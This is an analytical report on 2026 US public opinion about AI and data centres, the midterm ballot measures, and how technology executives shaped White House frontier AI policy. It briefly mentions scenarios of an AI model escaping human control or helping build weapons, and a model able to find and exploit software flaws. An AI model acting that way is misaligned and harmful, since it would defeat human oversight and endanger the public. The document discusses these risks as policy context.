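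AP-NORC also asked how important various goals were for the government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them.

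Democrats and Republicans may be drifting apart on the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll from the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll that autumn, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said something similar. Two polls from different pollsters with different wording cannot establish a trend, but a real split would make it harder to find the Republican senators that a federal law needs.

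### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between whole regulatory designs. In December 2025 the survey firm Dynata put their questions to 14,239 people, about 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

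- their aim was either people's safety or technological innovation;
- either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules;
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

In what political scientists call a conjoint experiment, respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The survey software combined the proposals' features at random, so if people chose proposals with a given feature more often, that feature was the cause.

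People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so those choices could not show which aim people preferred. In the other pairs, safety must have won by roughly 60% to 40%. People also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, but only by around 3 points each.

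| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
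| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaning to safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |

A 60–40 split is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than the Fox News result. Even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint of the rating scale. Many people who prefer government rules would therefore also accept rules written by companies, which helps a president who would rather offer a pledge than a law.

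Left–right ideology made no difference to which designs people preferred in the experiment. But in a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*) found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the surveys used different questions and AI was a newer political subject in 2023. The experiment is also a limited guide to frontier regulation, because none of its three settings involved a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon.

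### Why exit polls and other surveys disagree about salience

Surveys from the November 2026 midterm elections gave very different measures of how much AI influenced votes. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that in a post-election survey AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

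Most of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. The exit pollsters asked how much each issue mattered, so a voter could call them all crucial. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centres. The average voter therefore rated nearly four of these five issues crucial or major. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" implies that Cygnal's respondents had to pick one issue from a list. Someone who cared most about prices and somewhat about data centres would count towards NBC's 56% but not Cygnal's 1%.

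Other pollsters who asked voters to name one issue got similarly low numbers. Before the election, 3% of voters in an NBC poll named AI data centres as the top issue, according to the magazine Reason. The polling firm TrueDot.ai also found 3% in a survey of 1,952 registered voters on 29 October, and data centres ranked 14th of 15 issues.

TrueDot also tested how much the wording matters by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In total, 33% of that half said "a lot" or "some". People were more likely to report influence when the question assumed it. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the comparison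 between the halves hard to rig.

Poll results also depend on what the question asks about. Reason argues that voters whose electricity bills have gone up can blame a data centre and still tell a pollster that their main concern is the cost of living. It adds that 3% is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024.

For most purposes, TrueDot's 33% is a better estimate than 56% for the share of voters who gave data centres any real weight. The best estimate for the share who put AI or data centres first is 1–3%. A bloc of 3% could still decide a close race, because the margin would move by six points if all of them switched sides. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points after advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But many of the voters who put these issues first would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

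### Whether data centres changed votes

Surveys suggest a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic. Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Of the opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Because the survey was taken only once, it does not show whether people turned to the Democrats because of data centres or turned against data centres because Trump was promoting them.

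Republican voters provide the best evidence that other loyalties usually outweighed the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. In its wider analysis of the exit polls, CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, with the economy central to the result.

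The campaign was weaker evidence that opposing data centres helps candidates than the landslides might suggest. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed out that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Reason argues that the issue was important but concedes that Democrats who featured it in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. One explanation is that both parties were making the same case, which gave voters little reason to prefer either candidate on this issue. MPR News (2026) published an NPR analysis of $45 million in advertising that mentioned data centres, most of it arguing that they get too many tax breaks and drive up bills.

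### The ballot measures

Voters also decided on data centres directly. Ballotpedia, an elections reference site, counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40. Lundry, who built his own tracker, counted 47 measures in ten states and 46 wins for that side. About 260,000 people voted on those 47 measures, and 73% of them chose the restrictive side.

In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings by about 80%. Results were much closer when a measure set up a procedure instead of blocking something:

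| Type of measure (Lundry's count) | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centres at all | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| General process rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on data centres and passed with 87% of the vote. The only measure to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects.

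The pattern matters for frontier AI because a law at step 3 of the scale is a procedure, and people could not see it stop anything where they live. Five measures in small communities are weak evidence, and voters may not have connected rules that never mentioned data centres with the data centres they disliked. Still, these results give campaigners for an audit law no good reason to expect 80%.

The wins also came in favourable conditions, because the measures reached the ballot in places where residents were already fighting a project or expecting one. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in a June vote with no formal opposition campaign, after the developer had withdrawn in March, according to Governing. An industry facing a national law would campaign against it.

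### From power bills to catastrophe

Some of the anger about data centres is anger about AI. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose a data centre in their community, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls the buildings "a convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

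Other evidence points to local and practical concerns. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. People who mainly objected to AI itself should object almost as much to a data centre in another state. When TrueDot asked about worries, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. In the August survey, which let people answer in their own words, 28% raised the environment, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. The ranking changes with the question format, but about one in seven people raised concerns about AI in both surveys.

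People who worry about AI do not necessarily worry about catastrophe. In February, Cygnal (2026) found that 62% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 9% expected the reverse. When asked which worried them more, voters leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

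So only part of this anger is likely to carry over to frontier safety, and politicians can respond to the rest without regulating AI models. They can delay a building project, cut a tax break or make developers pay for the power grid, as the Senate's energy permit bill would. A visible accident could change what people fear. Unless that happens, campaigners for audits have more to gain from widespread distrust of AI companies than from this anger. Cygnal's respondents listed AI firms and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

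### When opinion changes policy

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as few voters were paying attention. He argues that lawmakers in those conditions depend on business for expertise and lose nothing by deferring to it. Once the public starts to care, parties compete for its votes and business's advantage shrinks.

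By this theory, data centre siting has become loud politics, and the industry is losing there. Most of the content of a frontier safety law would remain quiet politics, even after a loud debate over whether to pass one. Voters may follow an argument over whether to regulate superintelligence, but few will follow how the Commerce Department defines an independent auditor or which revenue threshold exempts a developer. Opponents who lose the vote in Congress could still get much of what they want when the details are drafted.

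In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years. Pollsters had asked Americans about these changes between 1981 and 2002. When Gilens and Page put the views of average earners, affluent people and organised interest groups into one statistical model, average earners had almost no independent influence, while the other two groups had a good deal. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

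Critics dispute what the model shows about average earners. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), calculated that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the model tends to underestimate average earners' influence. Gilens and Page can reply that people don't have much power of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too.

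Elites and the rest of the public mostly agree on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. The elite group preferred safety to innovation less strongly than the others did, but preferred government rules to company rules more strongly. Opposition to a law is therefore more likely to come from organised companies than from affluent voters. Gilens and Page's 43% figure is a low starting point for forecasts about a popular proposal, and even that is probably too high for a binding rule on a powerful industry, because they counted policy changes of every size.

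### Politicians who moved and one who did not

Some politicians did follow opinion on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of new projects as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas, told the Newsweek webinar that he saw this as a sign of growing public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling. Shapiro won, but Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new approvals. Many Republican candidates for Congress also backed away from unrestricted construction. Brown defeated Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, and a memo from the party's Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

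Trump moved the other way. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes how growing opposition brought him to the industry's defence. Before the election he said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre, and days after it he threatened to penalise American companies that build them abroad. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Disapproval puts less pressure on him than on a governor seeking another term, because the Constitution bars him from running again. His party's losses could still persuade Republican senators, who do have to face voters.

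These cases show that politicians will change position on AI infrastructure when an election is close. They are weaker evidence about frontier safety, where legislators have so far faced no visible political consequences for keeping their positions.

### Common misreadings of polls

Support for "regulation" in a poll doesn't establish support for a particular bill, though readers often take it that way. The 65% who told Annenberg that the government had done too little may have been thinking of children, jobs, fake videos or weapons. The Fox News poll found little agreement even on who should regulate. To measure support for the FRONTIER Act, pollsters would have to describe its audits and emergency orders and give the opponents' best argument.

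Sponsors also publish the polls that suit them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The figure came from Climate Power, an advocacy group, and its pollster, Hart Research. It may be accurate, but it measures which party voters trust on the issue, not whether the issue decided their vote.

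Several matching headlines can come from one survey. In 2025 one firm, SSRS, polled voters for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC, according to CBS News. In 2026 NBC and CBS both reported 76% opposition to a local data centre. These are two separate findings only if the networks did not share interviews, which is worth checking.

Small differences between polls are weak evidence of a trend. In mid-May, YouGov found 71% saying AI was moving too fast, but on a similar question about three weeks later, only Democrats reached that figure, and independents were at 59%. Few people change their minds that quickly, so wording and chance are more likely explanations.

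The article in Talking Points Memo says voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 cases, but according to Mills, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The restrictive side won 40 votes either way, but counting each win as a new local rule would overstate the number of new rules by almost half.

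## How technology executives influence the White House

Unlike voters, technology executives put pressure on a president mostly in private. In 2026, several changes in federal AI policy came soon after executives spoke to Trump, but it is harder to show that the conversations caused them. Trump already favoured light regulation, the companies wanted different things, and most of what the press knows about the calls came from anonymous sources.

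### Channels of influence

The most direct way for technology executives to influence the White House is to call the president. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article of 17 September 2026, reports that executives have gone straight to Trump about measures his staff were preparing. Some officials have told AI companies that these calls, along with the industry's own divisions, make it hard for the White House to settle on a policy. Officials also speak regularly to Altman and to executives at Anthropic, and Trump sometimes phones company heads himself.

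Some advisers come from the industry. The most prominent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs a White House technology advisory council. He served as czar as a special government employee, a temporary status with looser ethics rules than ordinary staff have. The Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. The firm's portfolio, worth billions of dollars, includes many AI start-ups and a stake in Musk's SpaceX. The firm also appears to own part of a frontier developer, because in December CNA named SpaceX as a signatory of the September accord, where earlier reports had named xAI.

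Some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. His holdings are a good reason to check his claims, but they don't reveal his motive. He has long argued publicly against AI regulation, and someone with no AI investments could hold the same view.

Executives also give money to Trump's causes. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have given $25 million, and Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. Huang has donated to the new White House ballroom, and Meta and other technology companies have made similar pledges. Such gifts may help an executive get a hearing, but Altman did not get what he asked for in September.

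The government also depends on companies for information. Some of the aides working on AI have had to learn the subject on the job, and have asked people in the industry to explain it. This dependence doesn't always favour light regulation. Anthropic's own account of its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws, did a lot to convince officials that they needed more oversight. One senior official called the model a "red flashing light".

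Companies can influence a president without contacting him. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" because governments need private firms to invest and hire, and that officials therefore avoid decisions that might discourage investment, whether or not anyone lobbies them. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports that Trump worried oversight could become a "blocker" while AI was bringing investment and jobs. If Lindblom is right, Trump might have worried about this even if no executive had called him.

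### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". The state can give an industry things it can't buy on the market, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors. Each firm gains a lot from these measures, while each voter loses too little to organise against them. Stigler tested this on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks threatened them more there.

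For AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will ask for regulation to shut out rivals. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that courts should rely on general laws against fraud and harm instead. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion in September. He found it strange that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and told reporters, "It feels a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse."

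Industry can also capture policy by preventing or weakening rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande found that this was the main worry among AI policy experts. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they interviewed 17 experts. Most feared that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals far ahead of others. The interviewees described these channels most often:

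| Channel | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show which channels experts notice, but not how often each one changes a decision. The interviews also took place before Trump's second term, in which a few executives have had easier access to the president.

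A forecaster can judge which kind of capture is more plausible by asking who would bear a rule's costs. A licence that costs every developer the same amount would favour incumbents, because start-ups have much less revenue to pay for it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it would be a poor way to shut out small rivals. A fast-growing challenger would still face new costs at each threshold. If the largest developers support the bill, a more likely reason is that it would override state laws.

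### How to test a claim of influence

A company can get the policy it wanted without having influenced the decision. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) compares three ways to measure influence. Process tracing follows a decision step by step and compares rival explanations for each step. Preference attainment measures how close the outcome came to what a party had asked for. The third method is asking participants who influenced the decision. Reporters also use this method when they write that a call changed Trump's mind.

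Each method has its own weakness. Preference attainment overstates the influence of people who already agreed with the decision-maker, a case the political theorist Brian Barry (1980) called luck rather than power. Participants may have reasons to exaggerate. An aide who has lost an argument, for example, may prefer to blame a late phone call rather than admit that the president was never convinced. Process tracing can correct for both problems, but it needs dates and documents, which outsiders rarely have.

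Four questions combine the methods:

1. What did each party want before the decision? Public statements are the best evidence, because nobody can revise them afterwards.
2. Who spoke to whom, and when? A conversation that took place after a decision cannot have caused it.
3. What changed between the last draft and the outcome, and in whose favour?
4. What else could explain the change?

### The order on reviewing frontier models

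In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order that would invite companies to submit their most capable models for government testing before release. Three officials often pushed for more scrutiny of AI: Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt banks; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. HeadTopics' *Trump AI Order Killed by Ally's Call Exposes West Wing Rift*, which summarises a Politico report, adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the order did not go far enough.

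The companies mostly disagreed about how long the government should have with a model. One draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some companies preferred about 14, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order.

The White House scheduled the signing of an AI safety order for the afternoon of Thursday 21 May and invited the heads of the largest technology companies. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the Washington Post and Politico, reports that officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had signalled he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to object that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice and that later administrations could abuse it. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks called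 Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone else. Trump cancelled the signing when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

Trump publicly cited competition with China as his reason for postponing the order. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him telling reporters he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". According to *Trump frena orden sobre inteligencia artificial tras presión de David Sacks* (MundoNow, 2026), which relays Politico's report, Sacks had told Trump that the reviews could hurt the country in its competition with China and that companies were already cooperating voluntarily. The similarity between their arguments is only weak evidence that Sacks persuaded him, because Trump already wanted to beat China.

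The timing is better evidence, because senior staff believed that Trump had approved the order, and the only new events in these accounts between that approval and the cancellation are the objections from Sacks and other industry figures. Sacks has also made a similar argument publicly. In November, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted on the podcast *All-In* that Democrats would make a federal department approve every frontier model and would use it to censor speech. However, the White House had already postponed the signing several times, so Trump or his staff may have had doubts before Sacks called.

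The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded Trump to cancel the order is weaker. The Post's three anonymous sources said that both men had warned him about it. Musk replied that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained. The Decoder puts the calls between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning, but Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Post's article, places them on Thursday afternoon. Trump told reporters about the cancellation that morning, so if the calls came in the afternoon, they could have hardened his decision but not caused it.

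These four secondary reports rely heavily on the Post and Politico, so they should count as two accounts. The Journal's September article adds a third, in which Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. She was in a good position to know, but she also had a reason to blame Sacks.

Trump signed a reduced order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, at the urging of Wiles and Bessent. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. That period was cut from 90 days, most of the way to the 14 that some companies wanted. Sacks got less of what he wanted. He had feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and the order creates a voluntary system. The government cannot use the order to approve or block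 a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), but the cancelled draft had also ruled out compulsory licensing, and that had not reassured him.

Sacks therefore probably caused the delay and may have helped the companies get a shorter review. Both versions were voluntary, so the practical stakes were smaller than the headlines suggested.

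### The standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, Google's Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, published an essay proposing an industry-funded body to set standards for AI. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. The White House version would have tested AI models before their release, whereas FINRA seldom tests financial products before they are released.

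Officials drafted an executive order to create a new AI regulator, according to two people who had seen it, cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August officials presented the plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg told him he opposed it, according to Politico reporting relayed in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. The Journal reported that Huang and Musk also objected in separate conversations with Trump, and that Trump did not agree to set up the regulator.

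In an essay that August, Zuckerberg wrote that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. It is less clear what he asked Trump to do. One person briefed on the call told Politico that Zuckerberg did not seek a reversal and only urged Trump to appoint people who shared his light-touch views. Such an appointee could weaken the body, so this request might have served Meta almost as well as a refusal.

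Trump also chose whom to call. He could have called Hassabis or another executive who supported the body. A president who asks a known opponent for advice may already be looking for a reason to say no, in which case the adviser has less influence than the call suggests.

The three executives said they feared that the body would concentrate power in their competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they questioned who would run it. This is Stigler's theory of regulation from the point of view of the firms that expect to lose. Hassabis works for Google, so their worry can't be dismissed as an excuse, but Meta, Nvidia and Musk also had an interest in avoiding any pre-release test, whoever ran it.

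*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to set rules for AI developers, so that no single group of companies would control the rules. A developer could choose to join one, and in return would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient body, and the proposal includes safeguards against that.

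Sacks preferred a looser system modeled on the Motion Picture Association's voluntary film ratings. He compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where AI models would queue for inspection, according to 张's article *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He also argued on *All-In* that the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government intervention.

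The executives' objections are the most likely reason the plan stalled, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about Sacks's call in May. Trump had not agreed to sign anything, and his staff were still weighing the FINRA model against the film-industry one. In early September officials still said the plan was under discussion, and by mid-month the Journal reported that Trump had not accepted it. Apart from Zuckerberg's essay and Sacks's podcast, almost everything known about the decision comes from unnamed sources.

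### The September accord

The accord of 29 September reportedly began at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Ashley Gold, Semafor, 2026) traced it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who were sitting next to each other. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg later discussed a set of principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over.

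Of the four episodes, this one has the best-sourced account of private influence. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Semafor had one source and two others who confirmed the story, while Politico had five, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. The two outlets' sources may overlap. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, and Zuckerberg has publicly praised the accord as "a start".

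It is much less certain that Zuckerberg caused the White House to choose a pledge over a rule. The Journal had reported on 17 September, before the dinner, that Trump expected to host AI chief executives at a meeting arranged with Johnson, so the White House would probably have wanted something to announce anyway. On the day of the accord, Trump also promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Binding limits were already ruled out, so Zuckerberg was choosing among voluntary texts.

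The result still fits his preferences well. He had objected to delays before release, and the accord imposes none. It lets each company choose its own auditor, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no central body to dominate. Other signatories had wanted more, which is one reason to doubt that the text reflects the industry's shared preference.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the leading developers to slow down, and Altman agreed with him. Two days later Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". He also wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

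Hours later, Trump phoned in to a live recording of *All-In*, where Sacks was on stage with Huang. Huang took the call, praised Trump's earlier comments and put him on speakerphone. Trump had already announced his position, so the call cannot have caused it, but earlier conversations might have. The Journal named Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang among those who frequently urged Trump to keep regulation light.

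Sacks also attacked the motives of those calling for caution. He suggested that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had drawn new attention to the issue, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). On the same day, he said at a Politico event that existing fraud and product liability laws were largely sufficient for now.

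The account of this episode relies least on anonymous sources, because Amodei, Altman, Trump and Sacks all stated their positions in public. Amodei and Altman had access to the White House, and OpenAI's leaders were generous donors, yet they got no government action to slow the race. They could still act alone, and on 29 September Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", sometimes by not training a model. But a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals, so a coordinated slowdown would have been worth more.

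White House officials complained to the Journal about mixed messages from the industry. Some executives were asking for help to slow development, while others were telling Trump that no new rules were needed. A president who preferred the second message could choose it and still say he was listening to the industry.

### Trump's own views, China and the stock market

Trump's opinions explain the general direction of these decisions. He had revoked Biden's order long before any of these calls. His opinions explain the timing less well, because they were much the same on 20 May, when his staff thought he would sign the order, on 21 May, when he refused, and on 2 June, when he signed a shorter version.

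The influence of executives is hard to separate from concern about competition with China, because executives and Trump use the same argument. Zuckerberg and Sacks warned that reviews would make the United States lose its lead, and Trump gave that lead as his reason for rejecting them. On 29 September he applied the argument even to cooperation with Beijing, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" A better test of executives' influence would be a decision in which a company's interests conflict with beating China, as they can when Nvidia wants to sell chips there.

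Concern about the stock market is a plausible motive, since AI companies account for so much investment, but there is less direct evidence for it. The June letter to Anthropic counts against this explanation, because a president mainly worried about AI share prices would probably have avoided it. A forecaster could test the idea by checking whether share prices fell before Trump changed course, and whether he softened other measures after similar falls.

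Executives seem to have the most influence when they give Trump a reason to do what he already prefers. Their calls can affect when he acts and how much he concedes to his aides. There is no evidence from these episodes that an executive persuaded him to accept a binding limit he opposed.

### Pressure from the White House on companies

Influence also runs from the government to the companies. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning of the June letter and no specifics. Sacks defended the administration the next day, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He had helped to stop a voluntary review three weeks earlier, but his opposition to a standing system of review evidently did not extend to a compulsory order against one company.

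That month Trump also raised the idea of the government taking equity in AI companies, which surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) described an industry that had bet heavily on Trump and in which some people now missed Biden-style regulation. In November Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back Huang, who had resigned over a scandal. The board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, according to Lau and colleagues.

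This pressure makes companies' public positions less reliable evidence of what they want. An executive who praises a White House initiative may support it, or may fear losing an export licence or a federal contract. Each company gave up little by signing the accord, and refusing might have angered the president. The most reliable evidence is what a company said before the White House took a position, or what it said to its own disadvantage.

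### Blocking measures and producing them

The four episodes suggest that access to Trump is more useful for stopping a measure than for getting one adopted.

| Measure | Executives in favour | Executives against, or wanting less | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on pre-release review | Lehane of OpenAI, broadly | Sacks; companies wanting a shorter review | Cancelled, then signed with 30 days instead of 90 |
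| Industry-funded standards body | Hassabis; reportedly many others | Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk | Stalled |
| White House accord | Zuckerberg, Huang and the other signatories | Microsoft and Amazon did not sign | Adopted, with no legal force |
| Coordinated slowdown | Amodei, Altman | Huang, Sacks | Rejected |

Technology executives probably find it easier to stop an order than to get a new rule for the same reason that blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, which is that it takes less agreement. An executive who calls to stop an order only has to persuade Trump not to sign it, while one who wants a new rule also needs staff to write it, an agency to run it and enough companies willing to make it work.

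Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. Reporters are more likely to hear about a call that stops a signing ceremony than about one that changes nothing. Aides may also have decided not to propose some measures because they expected an executive to object, and those decisions would leave no trace.

The effect of a successful call may not last. Sacks's intervention in May held for only twelve days, because Wiles and Bessent were still in their posts and could go back to the president. They and other officials have met almost daily since then to discuss AI risks. A forecaster should treat a cancelled order as delayed until the officials who wanted it give up or leave.

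Executives' access to Trump is less decisive when the measure is a bill, because they can ask him to veto it but one phone call to him cannot stop the Senate from writing it. Before the election, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that the bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

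Access may also have become more embarrassing since the election. On 6 November the White House called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). Private calls could continue, so fewer public events would be weak evidence that executives had lost influence.

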